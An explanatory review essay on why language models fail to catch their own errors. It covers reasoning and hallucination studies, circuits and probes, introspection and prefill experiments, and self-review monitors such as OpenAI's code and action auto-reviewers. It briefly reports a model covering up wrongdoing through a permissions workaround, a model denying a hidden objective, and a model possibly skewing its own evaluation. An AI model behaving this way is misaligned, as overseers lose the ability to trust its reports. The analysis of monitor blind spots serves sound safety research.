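Longer reasoning helps least when the model does not know the relevant fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on factual questions they had to answer from memory. For most models, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it used over eight times as many reasoning tokens.

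Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, cannot be worked out from anything else. In theory, further reasoning cannot add to the information a fixed model has about such a fact, because everything the model writes comes from the question and the model itself.

Longer reasoning made some models more likely to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers by 25 percentage points. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer when it reasoned briefly. In one trace, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure".

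Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it is the closest these experiments come to showing self-trust, because the model seems to treat its own guess as evidence. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through long traces, compared with 46% of the way through short ones. But the long traces were more than eight times as long, so the model probably wrote more text before the wrong answer appeared in them. The researchers did not test whether the model would have built on another model's guess in the same way.

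With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% on questions that required finding obscure information, and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy stayed flat and wrong answers rose by more than 10 points, even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. The model could evidently revise its beliefs when it found new information.

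### Why planted errors are easier to correct

Reasoning models can have almost no blind spot for planted errors and still fail to correct most of their own wrong answers. The blind spot measures only how much less often a model corrects errors in its own output than the same errors elsewhere, so a model that corrects just 30% of errors in both places has a blind spot of zero.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to find. For *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-5 wrote reasoning traces that had an error in the earliest plausible calculation and ended right after it. The model being tested therefore had only a few lines to check, and no later steps depended on the error. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), even a small Qwen model often found the exact step where researchers had planted an error in a chain of arithmetic or an equation.

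A reasoning model's wrong answers have already passed some checking, because the model corrects errors on the way to its first answer. *FoE* (2026) classified how reasoning models respond to errors within a solution. In the first solution of a trace, 67.1% of the responses were real corrections, and most of the rest were superficial edits that left the faulty logic in place. Kang and colleagues counted changes only after the first candidate answer, so their count leaves out these earlier corrections. *FoE* also found that one 8B Qwen model reflected on its work 62.5% less often in its last solution than in its first.

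The remaining errors are therefore mostly ones that are hard for the model to detect or fix. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four ordinary open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. The paper concludes that the main problem is failing to notice errors during reasoning, but the low solve rate shows that fixing them is also difficult.

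### Evidence from frontier models

Most of these experiments used small open models, partly because the developers of leading closed models don't let researchers read or edit the full reasoning. For newer systems, researchers can usually measure only how more reasoning changes the result. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5.5 a stricter code reviewer in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, but a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias in the older Claude Sonnet 4.

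Outside evidence seems to help frontier models more reliably, if they act on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool for checking whether the web addresses they cited worked. After correction, only 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, about the same as for Claude and Gemini. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the same tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed the tool's check. After correction, 7.5% of its links were dead, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds.

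## Whether models have internal machinery for detecting errors

Another possible explanation for why models miss their own errors, besides self-trust, is that they have no second internal signal to check against the probability of their answer. Behaviour alone cannot show whether such a signal exists, because a model might have it and not act on it. Researchers can look for it in the activations of open models.

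*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that fails even though the model can work out the right answer. The paper examines how four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) judge the addition of two single-digit numbers.

### Layers, heads and circuits

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the token's activations. Layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's attention scores show how much it takes from each earlier token. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the four models, has 28 layers with 12 heads in each.

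Information moves only upwards through the model's layers. An attention head in layer 12 can use what layers 1 to 11 computed about an earlier token, but not what layer 22 computed.

Circuit analysis looks for the few heads and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Its basic method, activation patching, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a solution with an error, which it labels "invalid", and save the activations.
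2. Run it on the same solution without the error, which it labels "valid".
3. Repeat the second run, but swap in one component's saved activations from the first. If the output moves towards "invalid", that component helps to detect the error.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster method that estimates the effect of every connection at once. Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce how strongly each model favoured one verdict over the other.

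### How a model can pass a wrong sum

If Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, the correct solution is "5 + 8 = 13", followed by a sentence saying that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers replaced 13 with a wrong number, such as 16, in the sum, in the final sentence or in both. A model scored only if it called the altered version invalid and the correct version valid, so always answering "valid" would score zero and guessing at random would score 25%.

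| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the final sentence only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The models caught most errors that made the final answer differ from the sum and missed most of those that left the two in agreement. The cause seems to be a group of attention heads in the lower and middle layers that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one head in layer 12 has high attention scores where the digits of the final answer match those of the sum. If a solution has 16 in one place and 13 in the other, the second digits don't match, but if an error puts 16 in both, all the digits match, as they do in a correct solution.

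Yet all four models produced the right sum every time when given the equation up to the equals sign. The researchers looked for where the models compute the sum by training a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers. The model therefore computes 13 only after the heads that compare the numbers have run, and the layers above those heads do not repeat the comparison.

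To test this explanation, the researchers copied Qwen's activations from layer 22, where the correct sum is available, into layer 1 at the next digit. The score on matching errors rose from 12.4% by about 81 points (the paper gives the gain as "around 81%"), with little loss on errors in the sum alone. Llama's gain was smaller.

Self-trust isn't needed to explain these results, because the models were checking solutions that the researchers had generated from templates, not their own. If the models had been lenient towards the text, they would also have missed the errors that appeared in only one place, but three of the four usually caught those.

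The same weakness could still look like self-trust in ordinary use. A model that miscalculates will usually repeat the wrong number in later steps, so its errors will tend to be the consistent ones that these heads miss. Writing out the calculation again should help, because a written 13 enters the input as a token and reaches the early layers. This may be partly why judges that reasoned before their verdict rejected more of their own wrong answers.

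The evidence on timing is mixed. If an early result helps, models that have the sum in their middle layers should catch more matching errors. The probe had some success in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which scored highest, but it also had moderate success in those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored lowest.

Another weakness of circuit analysis is that a circuit can explain a model's successes but leave out what causes its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on choosing which of two names completes a sentence. In one set of tests, the circuits made the same choice as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues' circuits may have the same weakness, because they were found using only prompts that the models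 had judged correctly. Their copying experiment is less open to this objection because it changed verdicts on errors that the models had missed.

### Error signals that a probe can read

Probes can also test whether a model's activations contain information about its own errors. An early study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), let four small models answer freely and trained probes to predict which answers were right. The probes worked best at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on this finding and also focuses on those tokens.

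The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of two simpler methods, using the best result where the researchers tried several versions. TriviaQA has trivia questions, and Winobias asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that involve gender stereotypes.

| Model and dataset | Asking the model if its answer is true | Output probabilities | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the answer |
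|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The probes beat the output probabilities in every row, often by a wide margin. This is evidence for the second signal that a model would need to detect its own errors, according to the missing-machinery argument. But the models used this signal poorly when asked directly. On Winobias, Mistral's own verdicts were no better than guessing, while a probe on its activations scored 0.92.

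But much of the signal was there before the model answered. The probes already scored between 0.72 and 0.82 at the end of the question. No error exists at that point, so they can only be measuring how likely the model is to get such a question right. A Winobias probe could score well just by identifying the sentences that go against a stereotype, if those are the ones the model gets wrong. The rise between the last two columns is the better measure of how much the activations reveal about the particular answer. It ranges from 0.06 for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.23 for Llama on mathematics.

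Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model mostly gave a wrong answer but sometimes gave the right one, or where no answer was clearly the most common. The model contained a usable signal favouring the right answer that its usual output did not reflect.

The researchers also trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers on TriviaQA. AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which a model kept giving the same wrong answer, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers. Correlated errors may therefore have the weakest internal signal.

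### Probes on reasoning models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied the method to the intermediate answers that reasoning models write before the final one. They used six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of problem were 62% to 91% accurate. But accuracy can overstate how well a probe detects errors. For QwQ-32B on the school mathematics set GSM8K, the probe was 83% accurate even though it classified almost every answer as correct.

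Testing a probe on problem sets it wasn't trained on shows whether it detects a general sign of error. The table gives AUROC for probes on the 8B Llama version of DeepSeek-R1. MATH and AIME are harder mathematics sets, and KnowLogic tests logical reasoning.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
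| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics did poorly on logic. The logic probe ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its calibration error on them was 0.17 to 0.31. The AIME results come from only 30 problems. Transfer also varied between models. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K, close to chance.

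Orgad and colleagues had found the same limit across ten datasets. Their probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but otherwise rarely detected errors better than the output probabilities did. So there does not seem to be one error signal that a model could use for any task. A developer using a probe as a monitor would need labelled examples from the tasks it will monitor.

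### Having a signal and using it

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked, so it may pick up a pattern that later layers don't use. To show that the model uses the information, they have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Tsui's steering experiment did this for the conversational-role direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct sum was readable in the higher layers but affected the verdict only after researchers copied it into lower layers.

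Zhang, Chen and colleagues offer indirect evidence that reasoning models don't fully use their internal information about whether an answer is right. They stopped the 8B Llama version of R1 as soon as a probe of its activations gave an intermediate answer at least a 90% chance of being right. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%, and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. Lowering the threshold to 85% cut tokens by about 24%, and accuracy fell only to 88.2%. The full reasoning had included many re-checks of answers that the probe could already identify as right.

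This inefficiency is nearly the opposite of self-trust, since the model kept checking answers that it had good grounds to accept. The experiment also provides little evidence about missed errors, because it acted only on answers that the probe rated highly and did not test whether the model could repair the ones rated low.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, found checking machinery that a model does use. They trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in the model they started from and in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. The claim that language models have no machinery for self-review is therefore wrong. But CountDown gives the target in the question,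 so checking an answer may only require comparing two visible numbers, which the consistency heads can also do.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may also register something internally but deny it when asked. The clearest examples come from introspection experiments that don't involve errors. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine Claude models at Anthropic, where researchers can read and change the models' activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept, and adding it to the model's activations in another conversation is called concept injection.

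When told that researchers might inject a thought, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It had no false alarms in 100 runs without an injection. In some failures, it reported no injection but still brought up the injected concept.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied such denials in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model almost never reported a concept that they had injected earlier in the conversation. But the logit lens, a method that shows what a model would output if it stopped at an intermediate layer, revealed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

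*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies a possible reason that models fail to report injected concepts. Some components promote "No" as the default answer, and the model reports a concept only if the concept's signal suppresses those components. Removing the activation directions that make a model refuse requests substantially improved detection.

A model that approves its own faulty work could have the same problem, if a trained tendency to report success overrides a weak error signal. The large effect of "Wait" on planted errors would fit this explanation. But nobody has shown that models use the same machinery to detect an injected concept and a wrong answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also warns that concept injection is a highly artificial setting.

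### How a model recognises a word it did not choose

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell a prefill from their own output. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

He then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the prefilled reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as intentional, and even made up a reason for having thought of it. He also injected an unrelated concept to control for the disturbance from injection. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled reply did not have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest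 in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some degree.

The self-trust explanation assumes that models can recognise their own text. This experiment suggests that they do so by comparing the word in their turn with what they were about to say, a cue that is not visible in the conversation. This would fit the finding that agents are most lenient towards patches they actually wrote, when those patches follow the prompts that led to them.

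But machinery that detects unexpected words won't necessarily detect false ones. When GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime, it had presumably been about to give that answer, so a check against its earlier intention would have missed the error. The same machinery that detects an unexpected prefill could therefore miss any mistake that the model was likely to make.

### What this means for experiments with prefills

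A model's activations depend on the tokens in its input, not on who put them there. If a researcher pastes back exactly what the model wrote after the same prompt, the activations are the same as before, apart from rounding. How well a prefill imitates the model's own output therefore depends on how likely the model was to write it.

By this standard, many of the planted errors in *Self-Correction Bench* are poor imitations of a model's own errors. Hardly any model would answer 3 when asked for 1 + 1. Trust in their own text could explain why the models left such errors in place only if they did not register the mismatch. Neither study settles whether they did, because Tsui did not ask them and Lindsey's results come from much larger models that had to answer a direct question.

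Prefills can also hide a model's leniency towards its own work. If a model shows no leniency towards another model's work placed in its own turn, the reason may be that the text was too unlike what it would have written. A safer design uses errors that the model made itself and leaves them in their original context. Where that is impossible, researchers could report the probability the tested model assigns to each prefill.

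Two studies from 2026 ask models directly about prefills. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that chat-trained models recognise their own generations and react to them. In its prefill test, the prompt tells the model (in one case Llama-3.1-70B) that there is a 50% chance researchers wrote the start of its response. It then suggests looking for abrupt changes of style and for phrasing the model wouldn't naturally choose. The model could therefore answer correctly by reading the text closely, as an outside reader might, without any access to earlier activations.

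*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models afterwards whether they wrote the text, and allows only the answers "me" and "not me". One version of the prompt warns of a "prefill attack", while another just asks whether the model wrote every word. The comparison between models uses the wording that elicited the most awareness, so it measures how well they can spot a prefill when asked in the most favourable way. In most self-correction experiments, models are not asked whether they wrote the text.

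## Self-review as a safety measure

When a model reviews text outside experiments, the text is usually its own, and developers act on its judgment. They have used self-review to train models, check code and decide whether an agent may take an action.

### Self-critique in training

An early example is Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a model to learn to avoid harmful answers without people having to label them. The first stage works as follows:

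1. Give a model trained only to be helpful a prompt that invites a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. In the same conversation, ask the model to identify ways in which its last response is harmful, using one of 16 written principles.
3. Ask it to rewrite the response without the harm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles, for four revisions in all.
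5. Fine-tune another model on the revisions.

The response stays in the assistant turn, where agents were most lenient towards their own patches. Even so, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did nearly as well when they revised without writing a critique first.

The model hardly needed to detect anything, because the request was worded as if the response was harmful, and with these prompts it usually was. Constitutional AI is therefore good evidence that a model can fix a fault it has been told about, but weak evidence that it can find one. Helpfulness scores also fell as the number of revisions rose.

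### Reviewing code and actions

At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer reads every pull request. The reviewer and the coding agent, Codex, use the same underlying model for different tasks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on people's pull requests.

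These percentages measure how useful the comments were, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. To estimate how many it missed, the team used bugs that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it was allowed less reasoning.

Correlated errors could explain the difference, though the bugs that remain in Codex's code may just be harder to find. The test may also understate the problem, because it excludes bugs that the earlier review model missed, which are the ones a related model is most likely to miss again.

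OpenAI also uses a model to decide when Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or refuses each request. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions go to this reviewer, and it refuses seven. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent oversteps its task, for example through an irreversible operation. The team used synthetic cases because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

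Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that it was using to evaluate that same model, according to the model's system card, which is quoted in the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) Anthropic acknowledges in the card that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. A model could also distort its own scores unintentionally, by overlooking a bug.

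### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each explanation for missed errors implies a different remedy.

| Cause of the missed error | Remedy that should work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the assistant turn, or self-attribution | A fresh context | The reviewer has to read the work again |
| Habit from training | Training on corrections, or a prompt that asks for problems | Extra training, longer reviews, more false alarms |
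| Correlated errors | A reviewer that makes different mistakes | Running a second model, which may be weaker |
| Knowledge gap | Tests, search and other tools | Building the tools and waiting for results |
| Evaluator noise | A more capable judge, or the same tools | A higher price for each review |
| Missing machinery | Working out the answer before giving a verdict | More tokens |

The best evidence for reviewing in a fresh context is still the coding experiment in which GPT-5 separated its good patches from its bad ones much better in a fresh context than in its own turn. A broader test in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found less benefit. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them. The F1 score in the table combines the other two measures.

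| Review | Share of errors found | Share of findings that were real errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Fresh context, with the original prompt | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh context was clearly better than only one alternative, a second review in the same session. Its small lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the study reported a significant advantage over the single review too, but the advantage was no longer significant after Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified.

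The study's set-up may also have hidden some of the effect. Each review ran as a separate process with no memory of earlier ones, so the "same session" reviewers probably received the earlier conversation as pasted text. If so, the study measured the effect of seeing the history, not the effect of having the work appear in the model's own turn. The model also hadn't made the planted errors itself.

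Reviewing in a fresh context takes little compute if the reviewer reads only the finished work, which Song puts at about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more for the session that produced it. If the reviewer needs the whole history, a fresh context takes more compute than a follow-up question in the same conversation because, as *Self-Attribution Bias* points out, the follow-up can reuse the stored computation for everything the model has already read.

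Correction training greatly reduced the blind spot for planted errors, but it is doubtful whether the training helps models repair their own errors. Prompting a model to find bugs needs no training, but it more than doubled the cost of coding agents' reviews.

#### When a different model helps

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. In the procedure they had in mind, a solver keeps producing answers until a verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of right answers approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The benefit of the verifier is therefore

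verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checks by a model in the same family, and most from checks by a model in another family. Verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

Stronger models gain less from checking their own answers partly because fewer of those answers are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 60% of the time, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, that share is 96%, a gain of only six points. This arithmetic does not explain why stronger models also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but correlated errors would.

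Choosing a reviewer model from another company does not guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. A reviewer with different weaknesses may therefore become harder to find as models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, though unlikely events would cause shared errors even among sensible forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different vendors shared errors, even with each vendor's more expensive models.

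A developer can sometimes get more varied errors from one model by changing the task. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal specifications, which state exactly what a program should do. Two wrong specifications in the same formal language agreed 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. In two different languages, they agreed 21.9% and 5.7% of the time. Having several different models solve the task independently also helped, but it used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

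#### When the model lacks the knowledge

Neither a fresh context nor correction training can supply a missing fact. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Tools can give a model information it lacks. When OpenAI gave its code reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run programs, the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, according to Trębacz and colleagues. But tests can miss errors too. All 55 wrong patches that Claude models reviewed in the experiment by Shen and colleagues had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests.

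### Testing a reviewer on its own work

Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. Its reviewer caught 90% of harmful actions in tests on other systems' actions, so the developer expects it to miss five. If it catches only 60% of the agent's own harmful actions, it misses 20.

Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm would restore the 90%, but it would also flag more harmless actions. The last row of this invented example assumes that the ratings of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the reviewer rates harmless actions the same no matter who took them.

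| Situation | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from tests on other systems' actions | 45 | 5 | 48 |
| The agent's own actions, same threshold | 30 | 20 | 48 |
| The agent's own actions, lower threshold | 45 | 5 | about 255 |

The developer would have to check more than five times as many false alarms to get the protection they expected from the tests. Fixing the cause, for instance by moving the review to a fresh context, might take less work.

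Developers should test a reviewer on actions by the model it will review, in the conversation format they will use in deployment, and set the threshold from the results. They need to repeat the test whenever the model or format changes. If harmful actions are too rare, developers can provoke them, as Khullar and colleagues did with misleading instructions in code. With fifty such actions, a measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. That would be enough to show that an estimate of 90% was too optimistic, but not to set a precise threshold.

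Changing the stated author cannot replace this test. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check in which models rated transcripts they were told Claude had written. The label shifted ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and by more for the older Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about the effect of stated authorship, but in the coding experiments, stated authorship also had little effect on models that were very lenient towards patches that appeared in their own turn.

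The developer can find the cause by giving the same harmful actions to different reviewers. If the same model catches about 90% again when it reviews them in a fresh context, the conversation was the problem. If it still catches 60% in a fresh context but another model of similar ability catches 90%, correlated errors are the likely cause. If every model does badly until it can run the code, the reviewers need tools.

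### Failing to notice and failing to report

A model may also recognise a problem and keep quiet about it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes instances of "covering up wrongdoing", one involving a permissions workaround and another involving access to the correct answer to a task. A model that covers something up has presumably noticed it. The experiments on self-trust test whether a model judges its work too favourably, so they do not show whether it reports that judgement honestly.

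To study whether a model reports what it knows, researchers must first be sure that it has the information. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an objective in its instructions and told it to keep the objective secret. When they later asked about it, the model always denied having a secret objective.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In each conversation, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of these conversations mentioned hidden objectives, yet the fine-tuned model admitted its objective almost every time, with an F1 score of 0.98. When it had no hidden objective, it falsely claimed one at most 1% of the time.

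This is strong evidence that training can change what a model discloses. It does not show that the model became better at noticing errors, because the hidden objective was in its input and it only had to repeat it. GPT-4.1 could probably also have answered the school questions correctly. The admissions did not improve the model's behavior, since it pursued the hidden objective as successfully as before. The method also requires training the model to give some wrong answers.

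The fine-tuned model also revealed more when the researchers asked a multiple-choice question before open ones, because after one honest answer it tended to give others. Staying consistent with an earlier turn may make a model defend a bad patch, but here it made the model more honest. The original model still revealed nothing about the objective, even when the researchers prefilled an admission in its earlier turn.

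*Self-Attribution Bias* cites *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues) as an example of monitoring in which a model reviews work presented as its own. Confessions could therefore be as lenient as other self-reviews. A model trained to confess may admit every fault it sees and still sincerely rate an insecure patch as safe.

Developers' claims about self-review often combine two abilities, noticing errors and reporting them. Hill's *Claude Opus 4.8 catches four times more of its own coding mistakes* reports Anthropic's statement that the model is about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its code pass without comment. The model could be noticing more flaws, mentioning more of those it notices, or both. The headline also overstates Anthropic's claim. For example, if the share of flaws the model let pass fell from 40% to 10%, the share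 it caught would rise from 60% to 90%, only 1.5 times as many.

### The case for keeping self-review

In the invented example, a reviewer that catches 60% of harmful actions still stops 30 out of 50. The share of harmful actions falls from 5% of all the agent's actions to about 2% of those the reviewer approves. That is a useful reduction for one extra model call.

Models are also often better at checking answers than at producing them. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), models that chose among several candidate answers typically did better than models that produced a single one, including when the same model did both. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-checking in newer reasoning models, but this may be because those models check their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check"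 appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Self-reports from models trained to give them may also be much better than the casual ratings in most experiments on self-trust. Training one Qwen model to answer questions about its own conduct raised its AUROC far more than a fresh context did, even when the questions came in the same conversation.

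A reviewer does not have to find most errors to be worth using. Trębacz and colleagues tuned OpenAI's code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would then miss more bugs, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They weigh a possible comment by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

By this standard, a reviewer that finds a quarter of the bugs can be worthwhile if its comments are usually right. They see a serious danger that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee and stop looking for the bugs it missed.

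A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same harmful actions as the first. If 20 harmful actions get past the first reviewer and the second independently catches 60% of harmful actions, eight still get through. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, all 20 get through.
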